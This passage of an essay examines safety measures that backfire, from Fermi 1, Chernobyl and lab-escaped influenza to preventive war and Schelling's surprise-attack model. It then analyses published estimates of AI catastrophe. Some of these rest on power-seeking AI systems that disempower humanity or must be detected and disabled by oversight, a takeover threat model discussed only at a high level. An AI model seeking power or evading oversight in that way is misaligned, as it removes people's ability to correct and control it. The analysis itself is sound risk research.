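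The cause is firmly established because engineers lowered a periscope into the vessel in August 1967 and saw the loose zirconium, as HyperPhysics' *Fermi I Breeder Reactor* describes. Workers removed the cones before the restart, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* considers a strong sign that the reactor had never needed them, though the owners may only have decided that the cones were more trouble than they were worth. The staff's response to earlier warning signs also contributed. The same organisation's *Meltdown Proof* notes that in June and August 1966 sodium was leaving some assemblies at temperatures up to nearly 50% higher than at others, and that staff moved fuel around instead of finding out why.

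The test at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 also had a safety purpose. If the plant lost its power supply, the emergency diesel generators would take time to start. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* explains that the staff wanted to know whether the slowing turbine could run the cooling pumps in the meantime. They had tried this the year before, but the voltage fell too fast, so they were now testing new voltage regulators.

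The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in its revised report, *The Chernobyl accident* (1992), that the test at least partly caused the accident. As the turbine slowed, so did the four pumps it powered. Less water flowed through the core and more of it turned to steam, which increases the power in this type of reactor. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test, disputed this in *Nuclear Engineering International*. He said that the flow fell by only 10% in 36 seconds, that the automatic regulator compensated, and that the power did not rise.

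If Dyatlov was right, a different safety measure set off the explosion: the emergency shutdown that the operators triggered. It drove the control rods into the core. Their graphite tips displaced water, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the power briefly rose. Neither the test nor the shutdown would have destroyed a stable reactor. Johnson (2019) points out in *Recap of Chernobyl accident causes* that the operators had withdrawn too many rods, the design was dangerous at low power, and nobody had reviewed the test for nuclear safety. The safety test therefore explains less about the accident at Chernobyl than the loose lining explains about the one at Fermi 1.

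### Research that releases the hazard

The H1N1 influenza virus disappeared from humans in 1957, when another strain displaced it. It reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977, soon reached the Soviet Union and then spread around the world, mostly infecting people too young to have been exposed to it before. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, but this one's genes were almost identical to those of samples from about 1950. *From where did the 2009 'swine-origin' influenza A virus (H1N1) emerge?* concludes that a laboratory had probably kept it in a freezer.

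The 1977 virus might have escaped during ordinary laboratory work or during a trial of a live vaccine. The evidence favours the vaccine trial. Many samples from the outbreak were sensitive to temperature, which *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* calls a marker of research on weakened live vaccines. The timing also fits. In early 1976 a swine H1N1 virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and scientists feared a pandemic. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization meeting that April, who had heard that several investigators planned live vaccines from the Fort Dix strain, urged extreme caution. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports that small genetic differences suggest the 1977 virus got out about a year before anyone detected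 it. That would be around mid-1976, when interest in such vaccines was high.

On the other hand, the experts were worried about a different virus, not all the 1977 samples were sensitive to temperature, and nobody has identified the laboratory or the trial. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* still calls the escape theories unconfirmed. That seems too cautious about the theory that the virus had been kept in a freezer, since nobody has a good alternative explanation for why it barely changed in 27 years. But it is a fair description of the theory that a vaccine trial caused the outbreak, which remains a plausible guess.

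A better documented incident caused no known infections. In 2005 a supplier accidentally sent the H2N2 influenza virus to laboratories in 18 countries, in samples meant to test whether the laboratories could identify viruses correctly. H2N2 had not circulated since 1968, so younger people had no immunity to it. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples.

Other researchers have deliberately created a hazard to study it. H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes how two laboratories, in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, tested whether it could evolve to spread that way, and produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. The viruses did not escape, but the experiments started a long argument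 over whether the knowledge was worth the risk.

### Safeguards that create new failures

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems where parts interact in ways that nobody foresees and a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Adding a safety device to such a system adds another part that can interact with the rest.

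The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or a cable had failed. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one of them had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders in America would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, which would have looked like the attack they feared. The flight and the crash are well documented, but the false alarm is Sagan's extrapolation. The crew could have watched the radar just as well from an unarmed plane.

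A door designed to keep hijackers out of the cockpit later helped a co-pilot crash an airliner deliberately. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that could not be forced. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out. The cockpit recorder picked up blows on the door before the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

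Whether another safeguard helps depends on how reliable the existing ones are. Take a fault that occurs in 10% of years, and safeguards that each miss it one time in ten, independently of one another. Each safeguard also has a 0.02% chance per year of causing the accident itself. With n safeguards the yearly risk is roughly

10% × 0.1ⁿ + n × 0.02%.

This gives 1.02% with one safeguard, 0.14% with two and 0.07% with three, but a fourth raises it to 0.08%. The best number of safeguards is smaller if they tend to fail together. Challenger's boosters had a second seal behind the first at each joint, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both.

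Sagan also warned that people may relax when they know there is a backup. If a weapons store adds guards, for example, each may leave an alarm for somebody else to investigate. Economists describe a similar effect, called risk compensation, in which people respond to added safety by taking more risks. In 1975 Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had cancelled out the benefits of compulsory safety equipment in this way. Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, granted that seat belts might make some drivers less vigilant, but thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise.

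The evidence favours Hirschman. American regulators estimate that a seat belt cuts a front-seat passenger's risk of death in a car crash by about 45%. Drivers would have to crash about 80% more often to cancel that benefit for themselves. Pedestrians get no protection from a driver's belt, so even slightly more reckless driving would harm them. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav looked for such harm by comparing American states that had passed belt laws at different times. They found fewer deaths among people in cars and no significant increase among people outside them.

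### Preventive war

A government starts a preventive war because it expects a later war on worse terms. Suppose war now would bring losses of 50 and war later would bring losses of 100. A government certain of the later war avoids losses of 50 by striking now. If it thinks the later war is only 30% likely, waiting has an expected loss of 30, which is less than the 50 from striking. With these figures, striking reduces expected losses only if the later war is more than 50% likely.

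The calculation depends on two beliefs, that war is coming and that delay makes it worse. A government that is certain of war but expects to be stronger in ten years should wait. The belief that war is inevitable matters so much because anyone who fixes the probability of war at 100% ignores the main advantage of waiting, which is that the war may never happen. The figures above also depend on the strike removing the danger for good. If the defeated enemy has a 20% chance of returning for a second war with losses of 100, the expected loss from striking is 70, and striking is better than waiting only if waiting has a more than 70% chance of leading to war.

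On 8 December 1912, having just learned that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it, Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned his naval leaders and Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff. Müller, the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, recorded Moltke's opinion in a diary entry, *The “War Council” (December 1912)*: "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." Admiral Tirpitz said the navy would prefer to wait eighteen months. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready then either, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

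The diary is good evidence of what Moltke believed, but weak evidence of a plan. Müller wrote that the meeting had almost no results and that Moltke had not drawn the obvious conclusion, which was to send Russia or France an ultimatum. Historians have argued about the entry ever since. *The First World War* reports that Moltke later urged the head of the foreign ministry to seize any opportunity for a pre-emptive war, and that senior soldiers and some politicians elsewhere in Europe also thought war was unavoidable and better fought soon. The war that began in 1914 had several other causes too, so nobody can say how much this belief contributed.

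Bismarck, the chancellor who had led Prussia into three wars before 1871, had already answered the argument. A popular quotation has him comparing preventive war to suicide from fear of death, but *We Germans Fear God and Nothing Else in the World!*, his speech to the German parliament on 6 February 1888, gives his reasons. He was asking for a larger army, and he acknowledged that many officers thought Germany could beat its likely enemies now. He replied that Germany was strong enough to defend itself even if the attack came at a worse moment, so it could wait and see "whether a war in the meanwhile may not become unnecessary after all". He also thought an attack would unite Germany's enemies and leave its own people unenthusiastic, because they would ask how anyone could be sure the war was unavoidable.

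Bismarck was therefore disputing every figure in the calculation. If accepting his arguments raises the estimated harm of war now from 50 to 70 and lowers that of a later war from 100 to 80, striking first is the better choice only if the later war is more than 87% likely. Germany did fight France and Russia 26 years later, but this does not show that war was already unavoidable in 1888. Nor does it show that Moltke was right, since his own advice helped make war more likely.

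#### A war begun early and a war that never came

In 1941 Japan acted on reasoning like Moltke's. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands had cut off its oil, and in September Admiral Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, argued that Japan's chances of winning would shrink as its reserves ran down. Japanese leaders planned to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and expected the Americans to intervene, so they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December. The attack started the war between Japan and the United States. It is less certain that peace would otherwise have lasted, because President Roosevelt might have gone to war over the Dutch and British colonies. But he would have needed the approval of Congress, and many Americans opposed war until the attack.

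Some Americans made the same case against the Soviet Union after it tested an atomic bomb in 1949. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases if ordered to. The Truman administration rejected the idea. Anyone who was certain in 1950 that a great war with the Soviet Union was coming, and would be worse if it came later, had a strong argument for starting it. That war had still not happened when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

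This does not prove that the risk was low in 1950, just as the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis does not prove that the crisis was safe. But it does show how much harm people would have done by treating war as certain. Advocates of prevention were right that a later war would be far more destructive, since both sides soon had hydrogen bombs. If a later war would have been ten times as destructive as one in 1950, striking first would have reduced the expected destruction whenever the probability of a later war was above 10%. When a later war would be destructive enough, opponents of preventive war therefore can't rely only on doubts that it is inevitable. They also need Bismarck's other arguments, or a moral objection to killing people for a war that their government may never start.

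### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two governments may both prefer peace, yet each fear that the other will strike first. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) illustrates this with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

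Schelling asked whether such fears can build on each other until two rational people shoot. He gave each side a value of 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Peace is the best result for both, so two sides that trust each other's judgement hold back. He then added a known probability that one side attacks anyway, through irrationality or a mistake. The other side's choices are worth:

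| Chance of an attack despite a preference for peace | Value of striking | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Above 50%, striking is better. The side that might have blundered can work this out too, so it also attacks, and war becomes certain. Below 50% on both sides, each can see that the other has no good reason to strike, and the only danger left is the blunder itself. Schelling was surprised to find that the fear either changes the decision completely or does not change it at all, so the layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing and there is no gradual spiral.

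The 50% threshold depends on how much a side gains by surprise. If a lone attacker gets only 0.2 and its victim loses only 0.2, striking is better only when the chance of a blunder exceeds 80%. A country can therefore make itself safer by weakening its own ability to surprise its enemy, if the enemy can see that it has done so.

A spiral does appear if each person's chance of shooting rises gradually with fear. If each person's chance of firing is 2% plus half of the other's, both chances settle at 4%, twice the original figure. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, they settle at 20%, and if each adds all of it, they rise to 100%. Nervous people may behave this way, but Schelling wanted to know whether calm people could too.

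Schelling found the answer in warning systems. A radar crew can mistake seagulls for bombers or bombers for seagulls, and with given equipment, reducing one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will order its crews to react to weaker signals. That raises the chance that it attacks by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to do the same, and so on. Each government is acting rationally, but both end up in more danger than if they had agreed to be less alert. He shows that if the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems, they would do best with no warning systems at all. The spiral can also weaken itself, because an enemy on higher alert is harder to surprise.

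One such false alarm happened on 9 November 1979, when a scenario meant to train crews for an attack got into the live computers of the American warning centre. The computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack, and fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack.

Schelling's suggested remedies include spending more on reliable warning, and even paying for the other side's system if it is poor. Some traditional disarmament would make matters worse. In a hypothetical case, each missile has an even chance of destroying an enemy missile on the ground, and a government needs 50 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively. With 200 missiles on each side, an attacker who fires them all leaves about 100. A treaty that limits each side to 20 leaves about ten, so the side that strikes first might escape serious retaliation. Schelling concluded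 that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missile numbers.

No nuclear war has started through mutual fear, so the evidence comes from conventional wars, and there is little of it. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars since 1816 that began mainly because one side feared an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

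In May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops against Syria. Egypt moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff at the time, said the next year that he did not think the Egyptian president had wanted war. Israel acted partly out of fear, but its government had also long said that it would treat closing the straits as an act of war. There have been three such wars in nearly two centuries, which suggests that governments usually resist striking first. Nuclear missiles might make striking first more tempting, because they leave leaders only minutes to decide.

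### Weighing the added risk against the removed risk

A protective programme can cause some harm and still be worth having. If the risk of a disaster is 2% a year and a programme cuts it by a quarter, the programme removes half a percentage point of risk a year. It makes people safer only if it adds less risk than that. In general, the added risk must be smaller than the original risk multiplied by the proportion removed.

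That test is valid only if the disasters are equally bad and the risks last equally long. If a programme carries a one-time 3% risk at the start and then lowers the annual risk by half a percentage point, it takes about six years to offset the initial risk. A vaccine laboratory that helps to stop a pandemic can be worthwhile despite many accidents if each would infect only ten people. But if an accident there could start a pandemic, even a very small chance of such an accident matters.

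The American response to the Fort Dix virus shows why a programme can't be judged by its outcome alone. Doctors vaccinated 43 million people in 1976, no pandemic came, and some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The government stopped the programme, and critics called it a fiasco. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, a virologist who had urged immediate vaccination defends the programme as a reasonable use of the science available in an unprecedented situation.

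Roughly thirty people died of the syndrome. The influenza pandemic of 1968 killed about one American in 2,000. If a swine flu pandemic had been as deadly and the vaccine had prevented half of the deaths, it would have saved about 10,750 of the 43 million people vaccinated. Vaccination would then have saved lives on average if the chance of a pandemic had been above 0.3%. But the vaccine could also have been made and stored until the virus spread. This would have avoided nearly all the harm, though it would have meant some delay if a pandemic came. The virologist's opposition to stockpiling is the part of his case most open to question.

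The vaccine caused paralysis, not influenza, so the programme did not bring about the danger it was meant to remove. Many supposed backfires are likewise ordinary side effects, which can make a policy bad without making it self-defeating.

### Hirschman's objection

Hirschman noticed that opponents of reform had argued for two hundred years that trying to reach a popular aim would produce its exact opposite. He named this claim the perversity thesis. People who use it rarely attack the aim directly. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution's promise of equality would end in rule by a few. Critics of England's Poor Laws said in the early nineteenth century that relief created poverty, and Charles Murray said much the same about American welfare in 1984.

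Hirschman accepted that perverse effects exist but thought them much rarer than people claim. He argued that most side effects only reduce the benefit of a policy, as with seat belts, and that some are welcome. He added that policymakers repeat their work and can correct what goes wrong. When he studied the records on Colombia's 1936 land reform law, he found that it had achieved several useful things, although most commentators said it had merely led landowners to evict their tenants. He also suspected that people enjoy finding perverse effects because it makes them look wiser than everybody else.

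Hirschman gives a reason to start with a low probability that an effort will backfire and to ask for evidence, but he doesn't refute any particular claim that one will. An argument can be a cliché and still be right, as Burke's was about France. Hirschman said that people out of power use the argument whatever their politics, and *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) also attributes it to both left and right.

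His best reason for expecting few backfires is weaker for catastrophes. Seat-belt laws affect millions of journeys every year, so an increase in deaths would show up and legislators could respond. The owners of Fermi 1 had a chance to remove the cones after a minor accident. A government that starts a nuclear war to prevent one cannot try again, and a laboratory cannot recall a virus that has spread around the world. People making such decisions must look for the perverse effect beforehand, with only arguments and near misses as evidence.

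### Successes that leave no trace

Any collection of backfires, including this one, suffers from a selection effect, because investigators seldom write reports on accidents that were prevented. Suppose a safety device stops ten accidents, fails to stop five and causes one. Investigators would report on six accidents and attribute one to the device, but the ten it stopped would go unrecorded. Someone reading those reports might decide to remove the device, and there would then be fifteen accidents instead of six. The locked cockpit door has the same problem, since nobody knows how many hijackers it has deterred.

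The bias can also make safeguards look more effective than they are. People who run a protective programme have a strong incentive to take credit for disasters that did not occur, and a laboratory that released a virus has a strong incentive to conceal it. A fair assessment therefore has to compare all the places that adopted a safeguard, whatever happened there afterwards, with similar places that did not.

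### Telling a backfire from a failure

After a disaster, people can easily confuse a safeguard that caused it with one that merely failed to stop it. The difference depends on what would have happened without the safeguard. The New Orleans levees that broke during Hurricane Katrina failed to hold back water that would have flooded the same land without them. But levees and drainage pumps had also encouraged people to settle on land below sea level. To the extent that people died because they lived there, the flood protection contributed to the disaster.

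Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a protective effort caused a disaster. A physical trace may lead back to the protective work, as the zirconium in Fermi 1 did. A trace is more convincing when the ordinary hazard could not have left it, so the unchanged genes of the 1977 virus are stronger evidence than its sensitivity to temperature. Where many places adopt a safeguard at different times, researchers can check whether accidents rise after each adoption and rise most where people use the safeguard most. An advance warning of how the disaster could happen is also better evidence than an explanation constructed afterwards.

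After a first strike, historians need to know what the other side intended, and they may be able to learn this from its archives. Orders for an attack only days away would suggest that the strike only made the war start sooner. Plans alone would not suggest this, because general staffs prepare for wars that their governments never intend to fight. For the 1977 influenza, a freezer inventory or the records of a vaccine trial from 1976 would be decisive, but no laboratory has produced either.

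## What is inside an estimate of AI catastrophe

Any estimate of AI catastrophe includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger, but forecasters rarely state that guess. Michael Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing before he began writing about AI risk, objects to the phrase "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on that response. He calls it a "conceptual hazard", meaning a concept that can lead people into mistakes just by using it. He does not think the danger is small, but he dislikes hearing people at AI companies discuss the number as though they were waiting to see what happens. He thinks the phrase is mainly useful as marketing, because when a respected person announces a very high or very low figure, others consider why.

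He is wary of pessimism partly because, growing up in the 1980s, he worried about overpopulation, acid rain and the loss of the ozone layer, among other things. He later noticed that many of the direst predictions had not come true, in some cases because people had largely solved the problem, often in ways that hardly anyone had foreseen. He writes that it is easy to confuse not knowing a solution with there being none. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) extends the argument to technology itself. He rejects the view that inventions arrive in a nearly fixed order whatever anyone wants, because the number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent most of them. The ideas and institutions that guide research therefore help decide which dangers ever exist. His argument is less persuasive for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than for most inventions,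 because several rich companies are already trying to build it.

The obvious reply to Nielsen is that a credence can include the choices. In 2023 he himself wrote that humanity would probably build superintelligence within three decades, "absent a disaster or a major effort at slowdown". That is a conditional forecast, and anyone willing to say how likely a major slowdown is can turn it into an unconditional one. Suppose a forecaster sees three possible futures:

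| What people do | Probability | Risk of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | 20% | 3% | 0.6 points |
| Strict safety rules, but no slowdown | 30% | 10% | 3 points |
| Unrestrained race | 50% | 30% | 15 points |
| Overall | 100% | | 18.6% |

Three people who agree on every line of this table can announce very different numbers. A campaigner for a slowdown might say 3%, the risk if governments take her advice. A forecaster who wants to win a bet would say 18.6%, the overall probability. Someone trying to frighten a parliament into acting might say 30%, the risk if it does nothing. A journalist who printed the three figures side by side without explaining them would wrongly suggest that these people disagree by a factor of ten.

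Unlike the total, the table also shows where effort would do the most good. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the race to the slowdown lowers the overall risk by 2.7 points, while halving the risk within the slowdown lowers it by only 0.3. If restraint by one leading company moved five points of probability from the race to the slowdown, the overall risk would fall from 18.6% to 17.25%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction is equivalent to saving about 110 million lives. An employee of that company who treats 18.6% as a fact about the world ignores the part of the risk that she and her colleagues control. The reply therefore shows that the concept is sound, but it does not address Nielsen's complaint about the people who use it.

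There is some evidence that the number does not make everyone passive. In autumn 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, calls that absurdly high, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. But Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and spoke disproportionately to safety staff, who are probably the least fatalistic people in these companies.

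### Estimates that average over the response

The older published estimates are mostly unconditional. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten, the largest part of his total of one in six. Both figures already include the effect of people noticing the danger and trying to reduce it.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) shows more of what goes into its estimate of the risk by 2070, which is the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

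| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced skill | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Someone deploys systems that seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| The systems go on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

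Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The probabilities for deployment and disempowerment depend heavily on how companies and governments behave. If people were certain to deploy the dangerous systems and fail to contain them, the same calculation would give about 20%. If better rules halved both probabilities, it would give 1.3%. His 5% is therefore an average over much better and much worse behaviour, although it looks like a measurement of the technology.

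Surveys leave each respondent to imagine how society will respond to the risk. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the research group has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers since 2016. The best-known question asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It mentions no date or policy, so one researcher may assume a treaty and another a race, and their answers won't show which.

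In the same survey, AI Impacts does set a condition when it asks about timing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 results, gives estimated dates for when machines will outperform people at every task if science continues undisrupted. A war or a worldwide ban on AI research would presumably count as a disruption. The dates therefore apply to a world without such events, while the risk figures apply to whatever world the researcher expects, so combining them requires adjusting for this difference.

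The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%. The mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2%. A small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10% because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. The range of answers matters more than either average. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, about half of the researchers gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%.

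Wording has a large effect. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice that of colleagues who answered the general question, although losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine, as it did when experts listed the violent endings of the missile crisis. The 2024 dates vary even more with wording. The researchers' midpoint was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

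About one in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. The answers also predate the events of 2026. AI Impacts did include a question about choice, asking what speed of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. The answers split almost evenly, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Researchers may have changed their minds after the summer's accidents, but a question about slowing or stopping may also draw different answers from one about optimism.

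### Estimates with a stated condition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* holds the speed of progress fixed. In May and June 2026 its panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's figures were:

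| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and ignores everything in between would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. These figures still average over different possible policies. Some panellists gave lower estimates because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

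The difference between 2% and 10% can't be read as the benefit of slowing down, because speed is partly a sign of other things, as the signing of a treaty was in the earlier example. Progress might be slow because governments restrained the companies, or because the methods stopped working. In the second case, systems would be less dangerous for reasons that no government could copy. Part of the difference does seem to be causal, since optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. A government that wants to know what a slowdown would achieve needs a forecast of the risk if it restrains companies that could otherwise have gone fast.

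Another common condition is "business as usual." In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks on that assumption and judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported this as a single 10% chance of catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

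The risks overlap, so 85% is too high, but even a much lower total would be hard to reconcile with the other panel's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute used a much lower threshold, asking about any AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050. The panel thought that if one does happen, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance by that date. The business-as-usual assumption can hardly explain so large a gap over five years. Dividing the danger into 24 named risks probably inflated the answers.

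In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. The title doesn't predict whether anyone will, but Soares made an overall prediction in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, where he called the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome". The overall risk can change even if the danger of building superintelligence stays the same. For example, if superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone, and there is a 60% chance that someone builds it, the overall risk is 57%. A ban that cut the chance of anyone building it to 10% would lower the overall risk to 9.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the most pessimistic writers about the technology, but on their view the overall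 risk still depends heavily on what people choose to do.

People often drop the conditions and dates from an estimate when they repeat it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but a summary above the article gives the period as "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives it as "by 2030". A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. The same risk spread over the time left until the end of 2030 would be about 2.4% a year.

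| Estimate | Event | Held fixed | Averaged over | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | Nothing | Efforts to reduce the risk, and everything else | 10% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Nothing | Incentives, deployment and attempts at control | 5%, later over 10% |
| AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in Portfolio | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date | Nothing stated | Whatever each researcher expected | 10% (median) |
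| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Speed of progress until 2030 | Policy, and progress after 2030 | 2% or 10% (medians) |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | A catastrophe by 2030 from a given risk | Business as usual | Accidents, misuse and other uncertainties | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies, with no date | Someone builds superintelligence with present methods | Very little | Close to 100% |

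The figure of 10% appears several times in this table, for different events. Hubinger and Nanda use it as a minimum, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that it did not seem unreasonable. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got much the same answer. He warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Experts read those polls too, so ten people who say 10% are weaker evidence than they would be if each had reached the figure independently.

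### Which routes to survival people can choose

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from the ways humanity might survive. The four layers of safety it describes, mentioned earlier, differ in how much they depend on people's decisions.

A technical plateau depends almost entirely on the technology. If the science is too hard, nobody can build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, and nobody has to act to prevent it. Money and talent affect how soon researchers find this out. A cultural plateau, by contrast, comes from a ban. Cappelen and colleagues consider several versions, from banning systems more powerful than today's to outlawing programming languages. They doubt that a ban would last, since people would first have to agree on the danger, and every country and company would then have a reason to cheat.

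Alignment and oversight each depend partly on fixed facts and partly on human choices. The difficulty of giving a powerful system compatible goals is fixed, but people decide how much to spend on the problem and how to treat AI systems. The three philosophers suggest that systems with rights and a share in the future might have less reason to fight. Oversight means detecting and disabling any system that would destroy humanity, and they are pessimistic about it because it would have to work for a few thousand years. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, which most safety engineers would welcome, adds up to a 26% chance of failure over 3,000 years. The philosophers also expect developers to respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones.

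The paper describes several invented characters with different views of the four layers. Two of them show how much can depend on a choice. Each layer's probability below assumes that the layers above it have failed. The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from its figures.

| | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau saves humanity | 10% | 5% |
| A ban does | 20% | 30% |
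| Alignment does | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight does | 40% | 10% |
| Overall risk of destruction | 21.6% | 47.9% |
| Risk if there is certainly no ban | 27% | 68.4% |
| Risk if a ban becomes twice as likely | 16.2% | 27.4% |

Doubling the chance of a ban lowers the alignment fan's estimate of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points and the cultural plateau fan's by more than 20. Both agree that a ban is a matter of choice, but they disagree about what would happen without one, which is mostly a question about the technology. How much someone thinks choices matter therefore depends on what they believe about technical facts that nobody chooses. In a note, Cappelen and colleagues concede that anyone choosing a safety strategy may need the probability of doom given that strategy more than the unconditional probability. This is close to what Nielsen wants.

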